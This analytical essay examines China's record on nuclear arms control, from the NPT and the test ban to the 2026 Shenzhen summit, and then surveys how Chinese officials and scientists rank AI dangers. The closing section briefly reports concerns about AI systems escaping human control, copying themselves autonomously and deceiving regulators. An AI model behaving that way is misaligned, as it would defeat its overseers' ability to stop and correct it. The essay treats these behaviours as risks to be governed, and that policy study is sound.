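Many Chinese analysts believed that the demand for three-way talks was little more than an attempt to blame China for the coming collapse of New START. The timetable gave them some reason to think so. In January 2020, Zhao (2020) wrote in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* that there was no chance of Beijing changing its long-held views in the year before the treaty expired. If Washington had insisted on Chinese participation, it would have lost the treaty and could have blamed China. Biden then extended the treaty without China, so Chinese participation was not necessary to save it. This does not prove that Trump's officials wanted New START to end, since they may have thought that a deadline would make Moscow put pressure on Beijing.

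In 2020 Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, presented arms control talks as a contest, boasting that the United States could win an arms race and "spend the adversary into oblivion". Zhao (2020) argues in *View From Beijing* that this threat could not work because Beijing is confident of winning a long competition. He thinks it also reinforced the Chinese belief that arms control is "a concession imposed by the strong and accepted by the weak".

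Some American strategists hoped that new missiles in Asia would persuade China to negotiate arms limits after words had failed. Their model was NATO's 1979 decision to deploy missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, after which Moscow eventually signed the INF Treaty. In 2020, IISS found early signs that the same approach in Asia was making the arms race worse. The comparison was also weak because Moscow had been negotiating limits with Washington for ten years by 1979, whereas China had never done so and was reportedly refusing even to hold bilateral talks on the subject.

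### Equal rules for unequal arsenals

Whether a limit preserves an advantage depends on how the negotiators write it. The table applies several rules to an American stockpile of 3,800 warheads and a Chinese one of 620, the figure Kristensen and colleagues give for July 2026. The American figure dates from 2021 but is probably still close, since SIPRI most recently estimated that 1,000 Chinese warheads would equal about a quarter of the American stockpile.

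| Rule | United States | China | American warheads per Chinese warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, today | 3,800 | 620 | 6.1 |
| Ceiling of 1,550 on deployed warheads, as in New START | 1,550 deployed and 2,250 in reserve | 620, and may add 930 | 6.1, falling to 2.5 if China builds up to the ceiling |
| Ceiling of 1,550 on all warheads | 1,550 | 620, and may add 930 | 2.5, falling to 1 if China builds up to the ceiling |
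| Cut of 50 per cent | 1,900 | 310 | 6.1 |
| Freeze | 3,800 | 620 | 6.1 |
| United States comes down to China's level | 620 | 620 | 1 |

An equal ceiling would not lock in China's inferiority. Under New START's limit, China could more than double its arsenal, and it might not even have to count its current warheads, because it is thought to store nearly all of them away from their launchers. The United States would have more reason to complain, since it would have accepted a limit that did nothing to slow China down. Chinese planners would worry instead about the warheads the United States keeps in storage, which New START never limited. It has more than three times as many of these as China has warheads in total, and could put some of them back on missiles if the agreement ended.

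An equal percentage cut would preserve the American advantage and leave China less secure, even though the ratio between the two arsenals would stay the same. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an attacker destroys 80 per cent of China's warheads and has interceptors for another 30. With 620 warheads, China could get 94 through, but halving its arsenal to 310 would reduce that to 32. If China also had to declare where its weapons were so that inspectors could check the cut, and the attacker could then destroy 95 per cent, about 15 warheads would survive and the interceptors could stop them all. The United States would still have 1,900 warheads, and the agreement would not limit its interceptors.

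A freeze would also preserve the American advantage, because it would stop China's build-up. If China reaches the thousand warheads expected by 2030 and the United States stays where it is, the ratio of American to Chinese warheads falls from 6.1 to 3.8. Under a freeze it stays at 6.1, and the United States gives up nothing unless it was planning to enlarge its stockpile. A freeze suits countries that are already roughly equal, such as Russia and the United States. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* reproduces Vladimir Putin's offer in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States acted in the same spirit.

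The last rule in the table is close to the condition that Fu Cong of the Chinese foreign ministry set in 2020 for joining arms limitation talks. It would require the United States to eliminate 84 per cent of its stockpile and China to eliminate nothing. Fu's condition amounts to a refusal, because no American government could accept it while Russia kept several thousand warheads.

The effect of a limit also depends on what negotiators count. According to the Arms Control Association, China has added 350 silos to about 140 older launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The total of about 490 exceeds the 450 silos the United States has for such missiles. Many of the Chinese silos may be empty, but China would count as an equal under a treaty that limited launchers and as a much smaller power under one that limited warheads.

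Washington never settled on any of these rules in its public demand, and Hiim and Trøan note that American officials had made few specific proposals that could suit China's interests. Chinese analysts had no detailed offer to assess, so they were mostly judging American motives.

### Conviction or excuse

There are good reasons to think the suspicion is sincere. It is much older than the build-up it might now be used to excuse. China called the test ban a fraud in 1964, and the PLA's scholars described arms control as a struggle in 2013, years before China started work on its new silo fields. The scholars were also writing for Chinese officers, whom they had less reason to mislead than foreign diplomats. American specialists also take the underlying worry seriously. A chapter in the US National Defense University Press's *WMD* (2025) accepts that merely pursuing Golden Dome could put China's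 secure second strike at risk for a time. It predicts that either a costly arms race or some form of three-way arms control will follow.

But the suspicion also serves China's interests. The 2013 textbook expressed concern about pressure to join talks at a time when China wanted to modernise its forces, and protecting that modernisation is one of the aims that Wu identifies in China's arms control tradition. China's position has also hardly changed as the gap between the two arsenals has narrowed. In 2020 the United States had about eighteen warheads for each Chinese one and now it has about six, yet Beijing still calls three-way disarmament talks unfair and unrealistic. SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security* found little sign at the end of 2025 that such talks were coming.

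China's 2025 white paper doesn't say what ratio between arsenals would lead China to accept limits. It says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament. In Security Outlines' *Moralising Arms Control Vocabulary*, Kristýna Kociánová, a student of Chinese studies in Prague, argues that this language makes China's refusal look like a matter of principle. She is right that the government offers no numbers or dates. But a country that sincerely feared a trap might also avoid naming a number, because its rivals would then hold it to that number.

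The suspicion may be bad for China, whether or not it is sincere. Zhao argues that China has long benefited from agreements between Washington and Moscow without contributing to them, and that it cannot expect this to continue. His main example is the INF Treaty. In the mid-2000s Russia complained that the treaty restricted its missiles while other countries, especially China, could build what they liked. If Beijing had addressed the complaint, Zhao writes, Moscow would have had "one less reason" to develop the missile that led the United States to withdraw. China now has to worry about American missiles in Asia that the treaty used to prohibit.

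The example is less decisive than it first appears, because Russia had other reasons to want the missile, as Zhao's own wording allows. Addressing Russia's complaint might also have meant limiting missiles that China relies on to threaten American ships and bases, and Beijing could reasonably have thought that too much to give up. Zhao's broader point is stronger, and other Chinese specialists accept part of it. *A Looming Strategic Arms Race in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Luo 2021), by a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, warns that an unrestrained race between the United States and Russia affects China's calculations about whether it could retaliate. The 2013 textbook also treats limits on the other two as valuable. The remaining dispute is over whether China should make any commitments of its own to preserve such limits, and with New START gone, no such limits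 remain for it to benefit from.

Washington could learn more about how sincere the suspicion is by making offers that address it. Zhao suggests a joint study of whether American missile defences could be designed to stop North Korean missiles without undermining China's ability to retaliate. If Beijing really feared those defences, it would have a strong reason to take part and would send engineers with detailed questions. If it refused, or agreed and then moved on to a new objection, that would suggest the suspicion was a bargaining position. One refusal would not settle the matter, because China might also stay away to avoid revealing what its missiles can do.

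Another test is whether Beijing's response depends on who proposes a limit. If Chinese strategists mainly distrust American motives, Beijing should respond better when the same limit comes from the five nuclear powers together or from countries without nuclear weapons. Hiim and Trøan expect Beijing to find such initiatives harder to ignore, partly because it fears isolation. If Beijing rejected them in the same terms as American proposals, the more likely explanation would be that it wants to keep building weapons.

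The most revealing evidence would be how Beijing behaves in areas where it leads. If China objects only to unequal limits, it should be willing to discuss its medium-range missiles in return for limits on American weapons that it fears, such as air- and sea-launched missiles. Neither government has tested such an exchange. Zhao thinks Beijing will take American proposals seriously only if they include limits on areas of US superiority. American officials have been as reluctant to offer such limits as China has been to discuss limits on its own advantages.

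## Agreements China joined and agreements it refused

China has accepted some arms limits proposed by stronger powers, despite its suspicion of them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 after rejecting it for more than twenty years. In 1996 it signed a ban on nuclear tests, although its own weapons experts say the ban hurt China's programme more than any other nuclear power's. But it has refused to declare an end to producing material for nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington after a single meeting.

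### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while all other members promise not to acquire them. China qualified as one of the five because it had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but it refused to sign, objecting that having two classes of members discriminated against developing countries.

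Trade gave Beijing its first reasons to reconsider. In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Nancy Gallagher of the University of Maryland describes how China entered the civilian nuclear market after opening its economy in 1978. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1985. Washington would not fully implement the agreement until China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China's nuclear industry was eager for Beijing to join.

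The government still waited seven years. Gallagher thinks the commercial benefits were not enough to persuade Beijing until Washington and Moscow changed their own nuclear policies. They agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to make large cuts in long-range weapons. Also in 1991, the United States decided to remove its nuclear bombs and artillery from South Korea. Beijing saw these changes as movement towards its own view that nuclear weapons are useful only for retaliation.

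China was also becoming more isolated outside the treaty. Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia all joined in the 1980s, which made it harder for China to argue that the treaty was unjust to developing countries. France, the only other nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, announced in June 1991 that it would join, and China did the same two months later. Chinese officials had also begun to worry about proliferation, particularly in India.

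Joining put almost no constraint on China's own forces, because the treaty sets no ceiling on the five countries' arsenals and only obliges them to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race. It did constrain exports. In the 1980s China had sold heavy water to India and small research reactors to Iran, but the threat of American sanctions was already making such deals less attractive. The decision shows that Beijing will accept rules written by others, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing will accept limits on its own weapons.

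### The test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty did limit them. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those a country needs to develop new warheads.

China supported a nuclear test ban while there was little chance of a treaty. In 1986, when the Reagan administration opposed negotiations, China gave up testing in the atmosphere and joined expert discussions on how to detect tests. Then in 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and told the next administration to seek a multilateral ban by 1996.

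The deadline came while China was in the middle of a series of underground tests. It wanted to replace liquid-fuel missiles in silos with mobile solid-fuel ones, which needed smaller and lighter warheads. It also wanted safety features to prevent accidental detonation, and was considering missiles with several warheads each. China carried out six tests between the start of negotiations in January 1994 and the end of July 1996, and continuing to test hurt it politically.

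The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so China could have dragged them out until it had finished testing. Instead, it made several concessions in the final year.

| What China wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A no-first-use agreement among the nuclear powers | China dropped the demand |
| An exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for uses such as excavation | China dropped the demand |
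| Satellites in the international monitoring system | The United States and others refused |
| Stricter conditions for starting an on-site inspection | China accepted a compromise |
| Inspection requests based only on data from the international system | China let governments use their own intelligence too |
| Entry into force only after India, Pakistan, Israel and the five nuclear-weapon states ratify | China got this, with support from many other countries |

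China never disputed that the treaty needed both monitoring stations and inspections, but it objected to the advantage that verification would give countries with their own satellites and seismic sensors, above all the United States. Most countries, including China, would depend heavily on the international monitoring system. China wanted that system to include satellites so that every member would have the images, but Washington considered this an unnecessary expense because it already had its own satellites.

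Beijing also feared that a powerful country would use inspections to spy, so it wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council to approve each one. That would have meant 34 votes, but the final text requires 30.

China had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States or Russia. Gallagher explains that a country with fewer test results finds it harder to modify a warhead and still be confident that it will work. China also had less money for checking old warheads and weaker computers for simulating explosions. This account of China's disadvantages comes from experts at its weapons laboratory and in the PLA, who had some reason to emphasise their sacrifice. China has since deployed missiles with several warheads each, so the test ban did not prevent it from using that technology. But the ban was still a restriction that China could have postponed by stalling.

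China got less than it had hoped in return for signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It wanted to work with American laboratories on maintaining warheads without testing them, but opposition in Congress prevented this. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999. China promised to ratify as soon as the United States did, and neither has. Gallagher found in 2019 that China had still kept its moratorium on testing. She thinks China learned that Congress or a new president could undo what American negotiators had agreed to.

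American officials now say China has broken the moratorium. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Geneva conference that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026), he said the Chinese military had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means weakening the seismic signal, usually by exploding the device in a large underground cavity.

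His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave more details later that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site. Yeaw called it a "probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes.

That evidence is suggestive at best. The event was very small, and the seismic comparison makes an explosion probable but does not by itself show that it was nuclear. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. However, Yeaw also said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its site in Nevada. If so, China has made its denial harder to check. An on-site inspection might help, but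 governments cannot request one until the treaty enters into force, which requires both China and the United States to ratify it.

### Did China learn or adapt?

In the 1990s, the American political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had come to believe in cooperative security or were only adapting their tactics to improve China's image and relative power. The test ban was a test case for this question. The answer affects how long a Chinese commitment is likely to last, because a government that signed to relieve pressure may stop complying once the pressure is gone, while one that believes in the agreement still has a reason to keep it.

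Johnston found some evidence of learning in China, which had developed a community of arms control specialists with links to the same non-governmental groups that had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev. But he expected the government to keep benefiting from the superpowers' restraint without accepting much restraint itself. Using evidence up to autumn 1995, he predicted that China would not commit to a test ban in 1996 if the ban would hold back the development of a more flexible deterrent.

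China signed, so the prediction failed. Johnston's underlying theory could still be right if the six late tests had given the weapons designers most of what they needed, because China would then have given up little by signing. The Chinese experts say the test series was unfinished, which is evidence against this, though outsiders cannot check how much of the series remained.

Gallagher rejects both of Johnston's explanations. She argues that Chinese leaders kept their own ideas and signed because they thought the superpowers were adopting them. Her evidence includes China's 1982 offer to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and to join talks on further reductions, if the superpowers halved their arsenals and permanently stopped those activities themselves. She thinks the superpowers had essentially met these terms by 1996.

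This explains why China signed the test ban, but not why it did so little else. Under the 1982 offer, China should also have stopped improving and producing weapons and entered talks on reductions. It did none of these things, although Washington and Moscow have cut their arsenals by much more than half. China can argue that the terms no longer hold because both countries have resumed modernisation and because of American missile defence. Even so, an American negotiator has reason to doubt that China would negotiate if its current conditions were met.

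China's behaviour after 1999 is the better evidence for learning. The US Senate had rejected the treaty, the United States was moving towards missile defence, and China had stronger reasons to test than when it signed. If China did stop testing, a wish to please Washington is not enough to explain it, though concern for its reputation elsewhere might be. If it tested secretly in 2020, Johnston's more sceptical reading would be much more plausible.

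### The fissile material moratorium

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile materials. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have declared that they no longer produce them for weapons. China has never declared this, although outside experts believe it stopped producing them around 1990.

China says it prefers a treaty that would ban the production of fissile material for weapons everywhere. Its diplomats have argued that a moratorium would be impossible to verify and would distract from negotiating that treaty. But the Conference on Disarmament has failed for decades to start the negotiations, so for now Beijing can support the treaty without limiting its own production. The objection about verification is also odd, because China asks other governments to trust its no-first-use pledge, which nobody can verify either.

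The difference in stocks is a better explanation. The United States and Russia produced so much material during the Cold War that they could stop producing it without limiting their arsenals. China has far less. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that its existing stocks might support about 1,000 warheads, so a moratorium would leave room for some 380 more than it has today.

In the 1990s, when China had far fewer warheads, the same moratorium would have had no immediate disadvantage for it. Beijing refused anyway, probably because it wanted to be able to expand its arsenal later if American missile defences improved. The refusal was prudent from a Chinese point of view, but from an American one it kept open the option of a build-up, which China has since carried out.

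This case counts against the idea that fear of isolation drives Chinese decisions. For about thirty years, China has been the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium, and it still has not adopted one. The source of the pressure may matter. Non-nuclear countries had long made a test ban a top priority, and Gallagher thinks China signed the ban partly to look responsible to the developing countries among them. Non-nuclear countries have put less effort into a moratorium, perhaps because it would not reduce the large American and Russian stocks.

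### Taiwan and the talks of 2023

Chinese and American officials met in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. Beijing suspended the talks in 2024 and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), cited its displeasure with American decisions to transfer arms to Taiwan.

China's objection to US arms sales to Taiwan may be sincere, but the sales alone cannot explain why it attended the November meeting but not the next one, because the United States had been arming Taiwan for decades. China had also been unhappy with the agenda, as its emphasis on cooperation over competition in 2023 showed. Suspending the talks let Beijing protest about Taiwan and avoid American questions about China's new silos.

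This kind of linkage has a longer history. In 1998 China and the United States agreed to stop routinely targeting each other with nuclear weapons, set up a presidential hotline and start annual consultations between their naval and air forces. The next year China suspended military contacts after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. Gallagher notes that each side has broken off such contacts to protest the other's actions. Washington did so after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It also ended its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

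But Taiwan did not stop China from signing the test ban. A visit by Taiwan's president to the United States in 1995 set off a crisis that lasted into 1996, in which China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and Washington sent aircraft carriers. China made its main concessions on the test ban during the same period, probably because blocking a treaty that most countries wanted would have damaged its standing with all of them, whereas refusing bilateral talks punishes Washington. The new US–China AI dialogue is bilateral, so China could easily break it off over Taiwan, as it did with the talks of 2023.

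### From the end of New START to Shenzhen

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Washington wanted the treaty's replacement to include China. The Chinese foreign ministry replied the same day that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", as TAG24's *China says it won't join nuclear talks "at this stage"* reports. Later that month, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the demand "unfair, irrational and impossible", as quoted in Sputnik's *China Rejects US Nuclear Talks Demand as Unfair & Unfeasible* (2026). She gave China's usual reason, that its arsenal is much smaller.

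American officials answered that the gap was closing. Yeaw said China might reach parity within four or five years. The US government forecasts that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American stockpile, so the forecast alone does not support his claim. He may have meant something narrower than total warheads. His complaint that China has never disclosed how large an arsenal it wants is more convincing.

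Beijing's public position barely changed over the following months. In a May declaration, Xi and Vladimir Putin criticised Donald Trump's planned missile interceptors as a threat to global strategic stability (Gulf Today, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by early October the Trump administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. Such visits would partly revive the scientific exchanges of the 1990s, which American politicians helped end because they feared China was using them to acquire military technology. On 16 October Mao again called the demand for disarmament talks unrealistic (Lenta.ru, *МИД Китая сделал заявление о требовании США к КНР*, 2026).

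Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They announced talks between their governments on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, but set no limits or timetable. Trump and Xi met separately the same day. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Taiwan came up there, and neither government announced a bilateral nuclear agreement.

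Daryl Kimball is unimpressed by the declaration in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). He points out that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results, and that all five made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022. He also blames Trump for letting New START expire and declining Putin's offer to keep to its central limits. Kimball is right that the declaration adds little on paper. It is more significant as a change in Chinese behaviour, since Beijing had refused for years to hold separate three-way talks on nuclear weapons.

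Xi may also have softened the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. His published remarks called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the demand. Trump, however, told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would stop building but wanted him to give up 2,000 weapons, which suggests the demand still exists.

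If his account is accurate, it gives the first figure for what China wants, and that is much less than Fu Cong asked for in 2020. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,800 warheads, nearly three for each Chinese one, whereas Fu wanted the two arsenals at a similar level. But Trump was speaking loosely, and Beijing has not confirmed any figure. Xi may have stayed silent about the condition just to be polite as host of the summit.

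Xi urged regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The joint declaration didn't include these proposals, but they would give American officials something to follow up.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with an agreement on notification before missile launches. China warned the United States before its Pacific missile tests in both 2024 and 2026, but has rejected calls for a new standing agreement. A later, more ambitious step would be a shared limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as in New START. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loaded every launcher. China's response to the proposal would therefore help show whether it objects to what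 it would have to give up under a limit or to accepting any limit at all.

### What changes Beijing's answer

The table compares these decisions. It leaves out learning, because outsiders cannot observe it separately from what China does.

| Decision | China's answer | Were the larger powers cutting their arsenals? | Cost to Chinese forces | Pressure from non-nuclear countries | Relations with Washington |
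|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Joined | Yes | Very low | Strong | Strained since 1989 |
| Test ban, 1996 | Signed | Yes | Substantial | Strong | Crisis over Taiwan |
| Fissile material moratorium, 1990s | Refused | Yes | Low at the time | Weak | Changeable |
| Fissile material moratorium, now | Refuses | No | High if it wants over 1,000 warheads | Weak | Improving |
| Bilateral talks, November 2023 | Attended | No | Very low | Weak | Briefly improving |
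| Bilateral talks, 2024 | Suspended | No | Very low | Weak | Dispute over arms for Taiwan |
| Three-way talks on limits, 2026 | Refused | No | Potentially high | Weak | Improving |
| Three-way dialogue on nuclear risk, November 2026 | Agreed | No | Very low | Weak | Improving |

Military disadvantage does not explain well which agreements China joined and which it refused. China signed the test ban despite the disadvantage, but it refused a moratorium and suspended bilateral talks when accepting the moratorium and continuing the talks would have weakened its military little. Military disadvantage probably matters more in China's decisions about limits on the size of its arsenal, which it has never accepted.

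Restraint by the larger powers and pressure from non-nuclear countries could each explain China's decisions on both treaties of the 1990s. China's early refusal of a moratorium suggests that pressure mattered more, because China refused while Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals. However, that inference depends on one case and on a judgement that the pressure for a moratorium was weak. The two factors may also have worked together, since the superpowers' cuts made it harder for China to justify its own tests to other countries.

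As an explanation, the state of relations with Washington fits the bilateral talks best and doesn't fit the test ban. It may also have helped in Shenzhen, where Xi described relations as "generally stable and improved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

Only one of these agreements, the test ban, placed a legal limit on China's own nuclear weapons programme, so any theory about when Beijing accepts such limits rests on a single decision made thirty years ago. China was then much poorer and needed foreign investment. Even if American and Russian cuts persuaded Jiang Zemin's government to sign, Xi's government might not respond to similar cuts in the same way.

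There is more evidence on talks, and another case may come soon. The United States, China and Russia have not announced a date for their nuclear dialogue. If Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan first, Beijing will have to decide whether to stay away as it did in 2024, though this time Russia would also be taking part.

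## How Chinese officials and experts judge the dangers of AI

China signed the nuclear test ban partly because staying outside it would have damaged its reputation. No comparable AI treaty exists for other countries to press China to join, so Chinese leaders' own fears matter more. Chinese officials and experts write about four different dangers, and an agreement with the United States would help with some more than others.

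| Danger | Example | What an agreement with Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | An AI system pursues its own goals and its operators cannot stop it | Much, because a system from either country could cause it |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Someone with little training uses a model to attack a power grid | Much, if companies in both countries adopt similar safeguards |
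| Threats to political order | Fake videos and automated accounts spread rumours about the Party | Little, because Beijing suspects foreign governments of being behind them |
| Falling behind economically | Foreign companies control the best chips, models and standards | Washington could relax its export controls, but limits on AI might make the problem worse |

### What officials put first

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an unusually detailed official account on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the country's internet regulator. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* gives his six threats in order:

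1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare".
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state, commercial and personal data.
4. Countries that lead in AI hold others back with blacklists, technology controls and closed models.
5. AI develops faster than the rules for governing it.
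6. AI changes warfare, as Chen thinks it did in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, points out that Chen does not mention human extinction. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) finds that he sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. But almost anyone in Chen's job would put political security first, so his list may reflect his ministry's priorities more than the whole leadership's.

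Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the article as a warning before talks with Washington. He thinks Beijing will not compromise on political security or control over its data to reach an international safety agreement. He may be too pessimistic about cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to China's networks. A government that fears those models has reason to ask how American companies control them, but also to want Chinese models with the same abilities.

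The United States has not consistently put loss of control first either. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and they quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If Chen's article is evidence that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest, these remarks are similar evidence for Washington seeing it that way.

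Chinese officials emphasise other dangers when they speak to foreigners. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 about autonomous weapons and terrorists who misuse AI. Earlier that year Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes his remark. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The statements in it are genuine, but MIRI chose them because they suggest China might cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of what Chinese officials say.

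Ma and Ding described dangers they wanted other countries' help with. Chen told a Chinese audience what to guard against, so his list is probably a better guide to what the security services will protect in a negotiation.

### Growth, control and human survival

In mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning about loss of control than any of these officials had given. The article appeared under the name Qingyuan, and *Qiushi*'s website summarised it later that month. According to the summary, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The summary adds that no country can deal with such risks alone.

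Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cautions that some may see the article as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change, and that Qingyuan does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely as a burst of progress.

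Even so, the article is better evidence than a professor's speech, because editors at the Party's journal have more to lose by printing an idea that the leadership considers foolish. The article also makes it easier for other officials to discuss human survival without seeming to repeat an American argument. But the same summary complains that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, while developing countries have little say over the rules. It treats safety and a fairer distribution of AI as subjects for the same negotiation.

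The same website had carried a different view in June. Yang Jianlei, writing in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, describes AI as a new tool of production that has no consciousness or moral responsibility. He blames the panic about machines replacing people on a poor understanding of the technology, and warns that this confusion could lead to "strategic misjudgement". He worries more about China's dependence on foreign chips for training and on software frameworks that foreign companies dominate. Yang cites the country's new Five-Year Plan, which promises to spread AI through the economy and society.

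In a September 2026 essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li also treats AI mainly as a tool for raising productivity. He thinks China is closing the technological gap with the United States and that the main constraint on AI is shifting from chips to electricity. Yang's view that China is vulnerable and Zhou's view that it is catching up both give Beijing reasons to be wary of limits, which could leave China less room to develop its own chips while it depends on foreign ones, or stop it just before it catches up.

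These writers can still accept some controls. A July commentary in *Qiushi*, which Sinocism published in translation, has a title that means "Let technology always be a human tool". Yang and Qingyuan could both support that aim, though they would disagree about how likely people are to fail at it.

Some Chinese commentators dismiss the American debate altogether. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September state newspapers described American calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve US dominance, and that the foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering". Yet the Global Times, one of those newspapers, also used the danger as an argument for including China, saying that its exclusion from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control.

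Chen's account of security puts political order first, and the economic writing puts growth first. Loss of control over AI now appears in authoritative texts, but it does not yet seem to outrank either. The government's spending and institutions suggest the same priorities. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes heavy Chinese investment in developing and deploying AI. For safety, the government backed a network of existing institutes rather than setting up a new agency.

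### Scientists, companies and policy scholars

Some of China's best-known computer scientists take loss of control much more seriously. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. The other founders were Zhang Yaqin, who set up an AI institute at Tsinghua, and two leading scientists from outside China, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. These Track II dialogues bring Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on public statements.

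At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself autonomously and deceiving regulators. Their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the joint statement from that meeting, whose signatories expect that within a year, groups with limited technical skill may be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can carry out now. They also ask countries to work together against the biological misuse of AI.

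Misuse by such groups is probably easier for Beijing and Washington to discuss than loss of control, because neither government has to admit that its own companies might build something they cannot stop. Scientists who attend safety dialogues are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so their statements don't show what most Chinese researchers think.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a similar case to a much larger audience. In a February interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, he said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer, probably won't work on superintelligence. He would rather slow down slightly and make AI safe than rush and put humanity in danger. He also wants an international body with the power to carry out its decisions. The interview showed that a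 Chinese scientist could publicly support a modest slowdown, though state media attacked American executives for similar proposals seven months later.

Chinese companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and this is one of the developments that worry these scientists. According to the blogger jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in general AI as capable as people, but not in superintelligence far beyond them. If that is right, they may regard self-improvement as ordinary engineering and see little need for special limits on it. American companies are also automating their research.

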